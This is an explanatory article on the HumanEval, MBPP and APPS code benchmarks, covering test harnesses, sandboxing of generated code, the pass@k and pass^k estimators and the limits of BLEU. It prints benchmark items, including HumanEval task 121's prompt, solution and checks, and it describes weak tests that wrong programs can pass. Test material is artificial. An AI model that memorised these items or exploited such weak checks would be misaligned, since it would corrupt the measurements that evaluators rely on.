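# HumanEval, MBPP and APPS: measuring code-writing language models by running their programs

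## How a program is graded by running it

HumanEval, MBPP and APPS are benchmarks for language models that write code. Each is a fixed set of programming tasks with tests that a computer can run. Three research groups published them within a few months of one another in 2021. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, which has 164 hand-written tasks in which a model completes a Python function from its first line and a description. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), which has 974 short Python tasks, each with a brief description and three tests. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduced APPS, which has 10,000 problems collected from coding websites, ranging from beginners'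 exercises to competition problems.

HumanEval, MBPP and APPS all grade programs the same way. A model writes a program, other software runs it on a few chosen inputs, and the task counts as solved if every result matches the expected one. Each of these checks is called a unit test. The tests are a proxy for functional correctness, which means that the program does what the task asks on every valid input, regardless of what the code looks like.

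### What a language model does when it writes code

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More exactly, it assigns a probability to every token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) that could come next. To produce a program, the software around the model starts with a text called the prompt, picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the program is complete.

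There is more than one way to pick the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to a different program each time. A setting with the name temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. The model first computes a score u for each candidate token, and the software divides all the scores by the temperature τ before it turns them into probabilities:

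p(i) = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

Jurafsky and Martin calculate the effect of temperature for a vocabulary of four words with scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The top word has a probability of 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5, and 0.95 at 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. At temperature 10, the four words are almost equally likely.

The choice of temperature matters for a coding benchmark because many evaluations draw several programs per task. Austin and colleagues drew 80 for each MBPP task at temperature 0.5. They found that low temperatures did best with one attempt per task, while higher ones solved more tasks with ten. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern. For one of their mid-sized models, the best temperature was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. Evaluators today may not be able to set the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude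 Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any temperature other than the default, and even on earlier models a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs.

The 2021 papers also differ in how the models were prepared. All language models are first pretrained to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set. Few-shot prompting puts a few worked examples in the prompt before the real task, without changing the model's parameters. Austin and colleagues tried both on MBPP, and fine-tuning on only 374 tasks added about 10 percentage points for most model sizes. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller models in their comparison on APPS's own training problems, but gave the much larger GPT-3 two worked examples in the prompt. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their model, Codex, on 159 gigabytes of Python files from the code-sharing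 site GitHub. A score therefore depends on how the model was prepared as well as on the model itself, and two scores on the same benchmark may come from models prepared quite differently.

### One task from prompt to verdict

A toy task shows the whole procedure. Suppose the prompt is the opening of a Python function:

```python
def count_vowels(text):
    """Return how many vowels (a, e, i, o, u) text contains,
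    counting capitals too."""
```

Along with the prompt, the author of the task writes a reference solution, a program that serves as the correct answer, and some unit tests:

```python
assert count_vowels("banana") == 3
assert count_vowels("Otter") == 2
assert count_vowels("") == 0
```

In Python, an `assert` line does nothing if the statement after it is true and stops the program with an error if it is false. A benchmark can include such lines in the prompt, which makes them visible tests, or keep them for grading only, as hidden tests. Here they are hidden, and the model continues the prompt with one line:

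```python
    return sum(1 for c in text if c in "aeiou")
```

Software called the harness then extracts the model's program, runs it in isolation against the tests and records the verdict. Extraction is not trivial. A model that has only been pretrained often continues past the end of the function and starts another one, so Chen and colleagues cut the text off as soon as a new line began with `def`, `class`, `if`, `print` or a comment sign. Most current models have had extra training to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and they tend to add a friendly sentence and put the function in a Markdown code block, whose fence of three backticks is not valid Python. The harness in *EpiCaR* (2026), a paper that uses MBPP among other tests, first looks for such a block. If there is none, it searches for words like `import`, `def` or `return` to find where the code begins, and if the function's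 first line is missing, it restores it. Inspect Evals' *HumanEval*, a version of the benchmark on the UK government's GitHub pages, avoids some of these problems by instructing the model to reply only with code.

Mistakes at this step can change a score by more than many new models do. *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking* (2025) describes a small model, Dream 7B, whose HumanEval result was around 8% below its developers' published figure. The model sometimps put its answer in a code block, and the standard evaluation script did not extract the code from it. After the researchers extracted the functions, the gap shrank to under 2%. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a similar artifact, in which a leftover code fence anywhere in a program caused a syntax error, even if the code was otherwise correct.

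Once it has the code, the harness joins the prompt, continuation and tests into one file and runs it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, publishes a harness adapted from OpenAI's. This harness starts a separate process, moves into a temporary folder, discards whatever the program prints, sets a timer and executes the file. If the file runs to the end without an error, the verdict is "passed". If the timer goes off first, the verdict is "timed out", and any other error gives "failed".

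The toy program correctly returns 3 for "banana". For "Otter" it returns 1, because the capital O is not among the five lower-case letters in the code, and the second `assert` stops the run. The verdict is "failed", with no credit for the first test. If the model had written `text.lower()` instead of `text`, all three tests would have passed. The benchmark repeats this process for every sampled program on every task and computes its score from the verdicts. The score is usually pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all tests.

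Harnesses differ in what they count as a pass. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, requires a special success message that appears only after the tests have run, so a program that exits without an error before reaching them fails.

The time limit stops faulty programs that may loop forever, but it also fails correct programs that are too slow. Chen and colleagues allowed 3 seconds on APPS and separately reported the Codex programs that gave no wrong answers but timed out on some tests. When a program's running time is close to the limit, whether it passes can depend on how busy the machine is. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* records a case on HumanEval+, a later version of HumanEval with more tests, where the tests for one task time out intermittently. An identical program passed in one run and failed in another, which changed one result from 0.616 to 0.612.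 OpenAI warns in the instructions for its HumanEval harness that correct programs may also fail if the machine is short of memory. These effects are small and matter mostly when someone compares results that differ by one or two tasks.

### Why the harness needs a sandbox

Those instructions show a sample run of 32,800 programs, 200 for each HumanEval task, which took about 16 minutes. That is too many programs to read before running them, and any of them might delete files or open a network connection. Chen and colleagues urged caution because generated programs are often wrong, which makes their effects unpredictable, and because GitHub, the source of Codex's training data, contains some deliberately malicious code. They also ran a lot of public code themselves to build training problems, without knowing what its authors intended.

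OpenAI therefore built a sandbox, an enclosed environment for running untrusted code. It had to stop programs from changing the host computer or the network, installing themselves there permanently, accessing sensitive resources or sending data out. Ordinary containers, such as Docker containers, can share resources with the host, which a malicious program might use to escape. OpenAI used gVisor, which puts an emulated layer between the container and the host, and added firewall rules that blocked all network traffic except what the experiment needed.

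The public harness does not include this protection. It comes with the line that executes model-written code turned off, so that users have to read a warning before they turn it on. Hugging Face's version disables many Python functions, such as those that delete files or kill processes. This keeps a faulty program from disrupting the test run, but a comment in the code warns that it is not a security sandbox, and it would not contain a malicious program. Inspect Evals runs the programs in a Docker container by default.

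### Why researchers stopped comparing text

Programs have to be run because comparing their text with a reference solution doesn't reliably show whether they work. For years, researchers mostly compared text anyway, usually with BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts how many short sequences of words a text shares with a reference. In the toy task, the failing program and the passing one differ by eight characters, so BLEU would rate them almost alike. A correct solution that counted the vowels in a loop would share much less text with either.

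*SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) points out that `if (b)` does the same as `if (b == true)` when b is a true-or-false value, but an exact comparison counts the difference as an error. Its dataset, an early step toward the present method, contains 18,356 C++ programs from a competition site, each with a line-by-line description in plain English and both visible and hidden tests. A system could try many candidate programs on the visible tests, up to a fixed limit, and then had to submit one, which counted only if it also passed the hidden tests. The model had a much easier job than in the 2021 benchmarks because people had already broken the solution into steps, but the grading is recognisably the same, and Chen and colleagues credit it.

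A year later, Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues (2020) reported in *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* that when their model translated functions from C++ to Java, only 3.1% of the results matched the reference exactly, while 60.9% returned the right outputs, which rules out exact matching as a measure of correctness. Their case against BLEU is weaker than they suggest. They write that it correlates poorly with the test results, yet the two measures rank all six language pairs in the same order in their main table. BLEU did obscure the size of the differences, since translations from Python to Java still scored 64.6 even though fewer than a quarter of them worked.

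The 2021 papers supply better evidence. Chen and colleagues took four random HumanEval tasks and plotted the BLEU scores of Codex's correct and incorrect programs. The two distributions overlapped heavily, so no cut-off would have separated right from wrong. Austin and colleagues found little relation on MBPP between a task's average BLEU and the share of programs that solved it, and they point to renamed variables as one reason. On APPS, Hendrycks and colleagues compared each generated program with every human solution to the problem and kept the highest BLEU score. Here are their figures for two of the models, beside the share of tasks on which the program passed every test:

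| Difficulty | GPT-Neo 2.7B, BLEU | GPT-Neo 2.7B, solved | GPT-2 0.1B, BLEU | GPT-2 0.1B, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 27.1 | 3.90% | 26.8 | 1.00% |
| Interview | 29.1 | 0.57% | 29.7 | 0.33% |
| Competition | 29.3 | 0.00% | 30.2 | 0.00% |

GPT-Neo's BLEU score rises with difficulty while its accuracy falls to zero. Some of that rise could come from the problems themselves, since each difficulty level has its own reference solutions. Comparing models on the same problems removes this effect, and on interview problems the much smaller GPT-2 has a higher BLEU score than GPT-Neo but solves fewer tasks.

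Running the code has since become the norm. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* (2026), a survey, calls pass@k the standard automatic measure and describes BLEU as "increasingly marginalized" in research on code generation. But many developers now ask a second language model to read a program and judge it instead of running it. Fetanat tested this on 421 tasks from HumanEval and MBPP, using a model whose output had become badly damaged, mostly by stray closing brackets. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter model from 2024, approved about 61% of that model's answers that were not valid Python. Across the three models in the study, 70,239 answers were invalid in this way, and none passed the tests. The judge's error was similar to BLEU's, in that it gave credit to code that only looked right. This was one incident with one fairly old judge, and a stronger judge might well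 do better.

### From a score to a claim about the model

Chen and colleagues reported that Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one program per task. Taken literally, the figure describes how often certain programs got through certain tests in a certain harness. Most readers want to know something else, namely how well the model can program, and to get there from the score they need four premises:

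1. A program that passes the tests is correct, and a program that fails them is incorrect.
2. The task was new to the model, so that the program did not come from a solution in its training data.
3. The score is precise enough to compare with another model's score.
4. The tasks represent programming.

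## From test results to a score: pass@k and its alternatives

After a harness has tested each program, researchers can turn the results into a score in several ways, and the choice can change the score greatly. On the introductory problems in APPS, Chen and colleagues report scores of 4%, 23% and 25% for the same Codex model, depending on how many programs it wrote for each task and how they chose among them.

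### Partial credit

One choice is whether a program earns anything for passing only some of its tests. Hendrycks and colleagues scored APPS both ways. Strict accuracy is the share of tasks on which the program passes every test. The test-case average gives each program the fraction of tests it passes and averages these fractions over all tasks. For P tasks:

test-case average = (1/P) Σ (tests passed / tests in the task)

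strict accuracy = (1/P) Σ (1 if every test passes, otherwise 0)

The toy vowel counter, which passed two of its three tests, would add 0.67 to the first sum and nothing to the second.

Hendrycks and colleagues had a practical reason for giving partial credit. The models of 2021 solved so few APPS problems that strict accuracy could have hidden real progress, and they suggested that later researchers might drop the test-case average once models improved. Their own results show why it misleads:

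| Difficulty | GPT-2 1.5B, tests passed | GPT-2 1.5B, tasks solved | GPT-Neo 2.7B, tests passed | GPT-Neo 2.7B, tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 7.40% | 1.30% | 14.68% | 3.90% |
| Interview | 9.11% | 0.70% | 9.85% | 0.57% |
| Competition | 5.05% | 0.00% | 6.54% | 0.00% |

GPT-Neo solved none of the 1,000 competition problems but passed 6.5% of their tests. GPT-2 passed a larger share of the tests on interview problems than on introductory ones, although it solved only about half as large a share of the interview problems. A wrong program often gives the right answer for some inputs, and where the only possible outputs are "YES" and "NO", a program that always prints the same word can pass many of the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues write in their abstract that GPT-Neo passes about 20% of the tests on introductory problems. That figure combines partial credit with the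 best of five attempts, and the matching strict accuracy is 5.5%. Chen and colleagues left out the test-case average when they ran Codex on APPS.

### Estimating pass@k

The next choice is how many programs the model may write for each task. Suppose that each program has a probability p of passing all the tests. Then k independent programs all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one passes is

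pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this quantity over its tasks, and pass@1 is simply the average p.

Nobody knows p, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from a sample of programs. The direct method, which Kulal and colleagues used, is to draw exactly k programs and count the task as solved if any of them passes. This gives the right answer on average, but it is noisy, because each task contributes either a 0 or a 1. Chen and colleagues drew more programs than they needed, 200 per task for values of k up to 100. With n programs, of which c pass, their estimate for one task is

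1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs that all fail. The fraction is therefore the share of groups of k that contain no passing program. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) likewise describes the formula as an average over every group of k drawn without replacement from the observed runs.

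The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. Any group of k programs chosen in advance consists of k independent draws, so the probability that they all fail is (1 − p)^k. The expected share of all-failing groups is therefore also (1 − p)^k. The groups overlap, but this does not affect the average. Chen and colleagues prove the same result algebraically by summing over all possible values of c.

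If three of ten programs pass (n = 10, c = 3) and k is 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 groups of five, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures. The pass@5 estimate is therefore 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. With 200 programs and k = 100, the number of groups has 59 digits, so Chen and colleagues' code avoids computing it. The code instead multiplies the terms (1 − k/i) for i from n − c + 1 to n. In the small example, this gives 3/8 × 4/9 × 5/10 = 0.083, the same as 21/252.

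Using the observed pass rate, c/n, in place of p underestimates pass@k on average when k is greater than 1. In the example, this shortcut gives 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.832, which would be exactly right if p were 0.3. But a model with p = 0.3 does not pass exactly three times in every ten. If someone repeated the ten-program experiment many times with such a model, the unbiased estimates would average 0.832 and the shortcut would average only 0.760. This happens because pass@k flattens out as it approaches 1, so a few passes too few lower the shortcut's estimate more than the same number too many raise it. With one pass in ten instead of three, the estimate drops from 0.832 to 0.410, while with five passes it rises only to 0.969.

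Chen and colleagues also describe the shortcut as drawing k programs from the pool of n and putting each one back before the next draw. The same failed program can then come up twice, and the second draw adds no new chance of success. They found that the gap had not fully closed even when n was more than five times k. Because the gap shrinks as n grows, a team that generated more samples would appear to have a better model.

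The formula only works if n counts independent programs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper about coding agents (systems in which a model uses tools and works through a task in several steps), illustrates the mistake of using the number of tests instead. Two invented agents each submit one program that passes 40% of its tests, 4 out of 10 in one case and 2 out of 5 in the other. The misused formula gives them pass@5 scores of 0.976 and 1.0. But both programs fail, so each agent has zero passing programs out of one, and pass@5 can't be estimated from a single program.

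### What a large k assumes about the user

Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval tasks that vary widely in difficulty for Codex and give its probability of passing each in a single attempt. The pass@10 and pass@100 figures below follow from those probabilities.

| Task | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to every number in a list | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sum the odd numbers in even positions | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
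| Unscramble a string, given the function that scrambled it | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Mean | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The relevant figure for someone who takes the first program and uses it is 0.36. The 0.80 is the chance that at least one program works when the user receives a hundred. On the third task, a hundred attempts contain 0.5 correct programs on average, so the user would have to find one correct program among 99 incorrect ones, or discover that there was none.

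The mean in the last row has to be taken after pass@10 is calculated for each task. Putting the average pass@1 of 0.36 into the formula would give a pass@10 of 0.99 instead of 0.63. Codex's results on all of HumanEval show the same effect. Its pass@1 was 28.8%, its pass@10 was 46.8% and its pass@100 was 72.3%. If all 164 tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass@10 would have been about 97%. Codex must have passed some tasks easily and failed others almost every time, which can't be seen from pass@1 alone.

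Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result when an oracle that knows the unit tests picks the best of k programs. A programmer who writes the tests before the code has something close to this oracle, and can run a hundred candidates and keep one that passes. But a programmer using autocomplete usually has no tests for the line they are typing, and wants to see one suggestion.

Chen and colleagues measured how much of a high pass@k remains without tests to pick out a correct program. They used Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one program per task and 77.5% when the tests picked the best of a hundred. When they instead picked the program whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, which is roughly the one the model was most confident about, it solved 44.5%. This method kept only about a sixth of the gain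 achieved with the tests, so most of the benefit of the extra samples depended on having them.

### Why the best temperature rises with k

The same reasoning explains why the best temperature for the mid-sized Codex model rose from 0.2 for pass@1 to 0.8 for pass@100. At a low temperature, the model writes nearly the same program every time, so if that program is wrong, a hundred attempts mostly repeat the mistake. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied but also spoils some programs that would have been correct, which matters more when the model gets only one attempt.

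Suppose, for example, that raising the temperature lowers p from 0.9 to 0.6 on an easy task and raises it from 0 to 0.03 on a hard one. Pass@1 then falls by 0.30 on the easy task and rises by 0.03 on the hard one, while pass@100 barely changes on the easy task and rises by 0.95 on the hard one.

A paper's pass@1 and pass@100 may therefore describe the same model at different temperatures. For Codex-S, the best temperatures were 0 for pass@1 and 1 for pass@100. Not every model does best at a low temperature when it gets one attempt. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to resolve a real issue from a GitHub project. With their own simple agent software, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks per attempt at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. For another model,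 Devstral-2, temperature made no clear difference.

### MBPP's 59.6% and Codex's 28.8%

Austin and colleagues reported that their largest model, with 137 billion parameters, solved 59.6% of MBPP's test tasks. They counted a task as solved if any of 80 sampled programs passed all three of its tests. This is pass@80, estimated by the direct method.

Austin and colleagues also reported that about 17% of all sampled programs passed, a figure that corresponds to pass@1. Many of the solved tasks had only one or two passing programs among the 80, so a user who asked for a single program on one of those tasks would have received a wrong one about 98% of the time. The 17% is the closer equivalent to Codex's 28.8% on HumanEval, though the two scores come from different tasks with different prompts. Comparing the 59.6% with Codex's score would make Austin and colleagues' model look twice as good as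 Codex.

Austin and colleagues considered the share of tasks solved by any of 80 programs a natural measure of success, because a user with tests could automatically discard the programs that fail them. They also reported the share of all programs that passed, to show how reliable the model was. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Putting two worked examples in the prompt instead of one raised the share of tasks solved from 55.2% to 59.0% but lowered the share of passing programs slightly, from 15.30% to 15.14%. Scoring by any of 80 also makes it more likely that a task counts as solved because an incorrect program passed the tests.

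### Filtering programs before grading them

Programming contest problems usually include a few example inputs with the correct outputs, which contestants can use to test their programs before submitting. Chen and colleagues used these examples to filter Codex's programs on APPS. They sampled 1,000 programs for each task, kept those that passed the three examples in the description, and calculated pass@k on the programs that remained. They called this filtered pass@k, and the ordinary version raw pass@k.

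| Score for Codex 12B on APPS | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass@1 | 4.14% | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| Raw pass@100 | 20.20% | 2.04% | 1.05% |
| Raw pass@1000 | 25.02% | 3.70% | 3.23% |
| Filtered pass@1, from 1,000 programs | 22.78% | 2.64% | 3.04% |

On introductory problems, one program from the filtered set did better than an oracle choosing from a hundred unfiltered ones, and came within about two percentage points of an oracle choosing from all thousand. Unlike the oracle, anyone with the problem description can use this method. But it requires generating and running 1,000 programs to deliver one, so a filtered pass@1 shouldn't be compared with another model's raw pass@1. The raw pass@1 of 4.14% is also a little low, because Chen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for every value of k and note that a lower one could have improved pass@1.

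The same table in their paper compares Codex's raw pass@5 on introductory problems, 9.65%, with 5.50% for GPT-Neo. The comparison is not direct, because Hendrycks and colleagues generated GPT-Neo's five attempts by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations and keeps the best few. The attempts are therefore not independent samples, and the 5.50% is not strictly a pass@5. GPT-Neo had also been fine-tuned on APPS, whereas Codex had not and received only one example from the task description as a hint about the format.

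Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, generalised filtering into a measure called n@k. A system writes k programs for a task, selects n of them using only what a contestant would know, and submits those n to the hidden tests. The task counts as solved if any of the n passes. Pass@k is the special case k@k, in which the system submits everything, and Codex's filtered pass@1 is 1@1000. Li and colleagues mostly reported 10@k. Limiting submissions reflects real contests, which penalise wrong submissions, and prevents a system from using the hidden tests to find out which of its programs work.

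AlphaCode needed another step after the example tests to get down to ten programs. The tests removed over 99% of its programs, but thousands could remain from a million, and many did the same thing in slightly different code. A second model generated more test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave identical outputs on them. It then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group. This worked best, perhaps because correct programs all behave alike, while incorrect ones fail in many different ways.

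With this method, AlphaCode's largest model solved 21.0% of the validation problems in Li and colleagues' contest dataset when it chose ten submissions from 1,000 programs, and 34.2% when it chose them from a million. Generating more programs made no difference when the system picked ten at random without filtering. Even the full method scored well below pass@k, so AlphaCode often wrote a correct program but did not submit it.

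### Measuring consistency

Pass@k never falls as k increases, since every extra attempt is another chance to succeed. For someone who lets an agent work unsupervised, extra attempts are extra chances to fail. Recent papers on coding agents therefore often add a measure called pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. Its unbiased estimator has the same form as before, with c successes in n runs:

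pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over tasks

For the three HumanEval tasks above, the mean pass^10 is 0.12 and the mean pass@10 is 0.63. Nearly all of the 0.12 comes from the easiest task.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times on every SWE-bench Verified task. DeepSWE-preview, this time with a more elaborate set of tools, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, so it reliably solved fewer than half as many tasks as its pass@1 might suggest. Devstral-2 was steadier, with 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% on the same three measures. *SWE Atlas* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, shows a similar spread, with scores for solving a task at least once in three attempts two to three times as high as scores for solving it all three times. According to Bjarnason and colleagues, most researchers still run an agent once per task and report pass@1 alone,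 which hides both these differences and the noise in the score.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends pass@k where a person can choose the best of several outputs, as in code generation, and pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, where an agent works without supervision. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time has a pass@3 of about 97% and a pass^3 of 34.3%. The advice is sensible, but the paper calculates pass^k as (c/n)^k, where c is the number of successes in n runs. Like the shortcut for pass@k, this treats the observed success rate as the true one, but it makes the result too high on average instead of too low. With seven successes in ten runs, the formula gives a pass^3 of 34.3%, while the unbiased estimate is 29.2%.

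A separate dispute concerns very large values of k. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used them to find the limit of what a model can solve. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, which here rewards a model for correct answers or passing programs. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the original models overtook them at large k, on both coding and mathematics benchmarks. They concluded that the training made models more reliable on problems they could already solve but did not enable them to solve new ones.

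Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) object that pass@k counts any task with a nonzero chance of success as solved if k is large enough. (Their paper, *Beyond Pass@k*, is unrelated to the one above with the same main title.) On one set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers, an untrained model reached a pass@k of 100% after 8,192 tries, largely by guessing. This part of the objection is weaker for code because, as Yue and colleagues point out, it is nearly impossible to guess a program that passes every unit test, although that depends on how good the tests are.

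In code as much as in mathematics, a large k makes a task that the model solves once in a hundred attempts look almost the same as one it always solves. Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. They imagine one model that passes each task in half of its attempts and another that always passes half the tasks and never passes the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but the first has a pass@5 of 0.97 while the second stays at 0.5. At τ = 0.8 the order is reversed, because the first model solves no task that reliably and the second solves half of them.

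Results at large k also depend on very small probabilities that are hard to measure. In an example from Yang (2026), *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, a model that solves a task with probability 0.01 per attempt has a pass@256 of 0.92. If training reduces the probability to 0.0001, pass@256 falls to 0.025, although pass@1 barely changes. Yang re-examined nine public models trained by reinforcement learning, mainly on mathematics, and found that just one met the paper's statistical standard for a real crossover with the original model, and it did so narrowly. Limits on answer length also distorted the comparison, because every unfinished answer counted as a failure. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one original model hit the limit in 30.6% of its attempts and its trained version in 12.2%. With longer limits and new problems, two small models showed real crossovers, between about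 10 and 60 attempts, but two larger ones showed none.

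## HumanEval: completing a function from its description

Engineers and researchers at OpenAI wrote HumanEval's 164 tasks themselves. Each task has a prompt, a reference solution, a test function, an identifying number and the name of the function that the tests call. The prompt contains the function's signature (its first line) and docstring (its description).

### Inside a task

Task 121 is the one in the earlier table that Codex passed in 17% of its attempts. Its prompt, slightly shortened, is:

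```python
def solution(lst):
    """... return the sum of all of the odd elements
    that are in even positions.

    solution([5, 8, 7, 1]) ==> 12
    solution([30, 13, 24, 321]) ==> 0
    """
```

One line is enough to complete it:

```python
    return sum(x for x in lst[::2] if x % 2 == 1)
```

`lst[::2]` takes every second element, starting with the first. The description doesn't settle what an even position is, but the examples do. Python counts positions from 0, so the elements in even positions in the first example are 5 and 7, which add up to 12. Someone who counted from 1 would get an answer of 1.

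The tests are in a function with the name `check`:

```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate([5, 8, 7, 1]) == 12
    assert candidate([5, 9]) == 5
    assert candidate([3, 13, 2, 9]) == 3
    # and four more checks of the same kind
```

The word `candidate` stands for the function under test. In Hugging Face's harness, the assembled program ends with the line `check(solution)`, which runs all seven checks on the model's function. Three of the seven repeat examples from the full prompt, so only four use inputs that are not in the prompt. Nearly every prompt has examples like these. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023), which used HumanEval, needed its own examples for only three tasks. Some prompts also supply a working helper function. For example, the prompt for task 10, which is to extend a string into a palindrome, includes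 a function that recognises palindromes.

The test functions vary in quality. Task 34 has only one check. In the Hugging Face copy of the dataset, several tasks contain the line `assert True`, which can never fail. The first three checks in task 33 compare the outputs of `candidate` and `sort_third`, but in the assembled program both names refer to the model's own function. A wrong function passes these checks as long as it runs and gives the same answer twice, so only the task's other checks can catch the mistake.

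These irregularities also make it hard to state how many tests HumanEval has. Chen and colleagues give an average of 7.7 per task, and *ConAIR* (2024) gives 7.77. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023), which introduced HumanEval+, gives an average of 9.6 and a median of 7. Most of the difference comes from four tasks whose test functions loop over random inputs. Liu and colleagues count each pass through the loop as a test, which gives these tasks more than 100 tests each. Without them, the average is 7.3. The remaining difference from 7.7 may depend on whether one counts lines such as `assert True`. One of the four tasks is to add two numbers, so having many tests doesn't mean that a task is hard.

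### Why OpenAI wrote the tasks by hand

Hendrycks and colleagues collected existing problems from the web for APPS. Chen and colleagues at OpenAI chose not to do this for HumanEval because Codex had trained on a large share of the public Python code on GitHub, which included solutions to many published problems. They mention more than ten public repositories with solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site that was one of the sources for APPS. A model that had seen those solutions might reproduce one instead of solving the problem.

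Writing new tasks made it unlikely that Codex had seen their exact text. OpenAI collected the training data in May 2020, and Chen and colleagues released the benchmark in July 2021. But writing new tasks did not make the underlying problems new. HumanEval includes functions that test whether a number is prime, find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and return the length of a string, all of which programmers had written many times before. In its description of the dataset, OpenAI presents hand-writing as a way to ensure that the tasks were not in the training data, but the paper notes that hand-writing does not guarantee novelty.

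Some tasks resemble well-known exercises but need a different solution, so a model that recited a memorised answer would fail. FizzBuzz is a beginner's exercise about multiples of 3 and 5, but HumanEval's `fizz_buzz` function has to count how often the digit 7 appears in certain multiples of 11 and 13.

Writing the tasks by hand could also keep them out of training data only temporarily. OpenAI published the tasks and their solutions on GitHub, and it warns in its description of the dataset that later collections of GitHub code will probably include them.

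### What the tasks cover

Chen and colleagues describe the tasks as a test of language comprehension, reasoning, algorithms and simple mathematics, and compare some of them to easy questions in software job interviews. Language comprehension matters even when the code is as easy to write as a loop that counts letters. Their paper prints eight random Codex programs for a task much like the toy vowel counter, except that "y" counts as a vowel only at the end of a word. All eight are wrong because Codex missed details of the description. Four count every "y", three never count it, and one returns 0. None of them handles capital letters, although one of the examples in the prompt is "ACEDY".

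A few tasks require some insight. In task 129, the model has to write a function that takes a square grid containing each number from 1 to N² once and finds the path of k cells whose list of values comes first in lexicographic order. The best path starts at 1 and alternates between 1 and its smallest neighbour, so the reference solution builds that path directly instead of searching through the many possible ones.

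Most HumanEval tasks are simple. For *PythonSaga*, Yadav, Beniwal and Singh (2024) had five computer science postgraduates label each task with the programming concept most important for solving it, chosen from a list of 38. Five concepts accounted for 72.1% of the tasks: mathematics, control flow, basic data structures, variables and data types, and built-in functions. The students found no tasks that were mainly about object-oriented programming, linked lists, trees, graphs or backtracking. By majority vote, they rated 84.8% of the tasks easy, 14.6% medium and 0.6% (one task) hard.

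The students all had at least three years of experience with Python and competitive programming, so "easy" here means easy for programmers with that experience. Each task could have only one label, which hides any secondary concepts. *MHPP* (2024) instead sorts the tasks by what makes them difficult for language models and puts only 17.7% in its "basic" category, whereas about 78% of the labels in Yadav and colleagues' study were for basic concepts. The two papers define "basic" differently, so neither figure is much use without its definition.

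HumanEval's format excludes much of what programmers do. Each solution is a standalone function, so the model never has to work within an existing project, design a class or decide what the program should do. Researchers have since built benchmarks for some of these skills. *CodeEval* (2026) lists one with 230 functions that depend on other code in their projects, and another in which the model writes whole classes.

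The narrow format is an advantage for some purposes. *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses HumanEval to compare 1,968 programs from twelve combinations of model and generation method. The researchers chose HumanEval over a collection of real conversations between developers and ChatGPT because each task has a fixed description, tests and environment, which makes differences between the programs easier to trace to the method that produced them.

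### The results in 2021

Chen and colleagues tested Codex at several sizes and compared it with GPT-Neo and GPT-J, two openly available models:

| Model | Parameters | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 6.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex | 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex | 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 59.5% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |
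| Codex-S | 12 billion | 37.7% | 77.5% |

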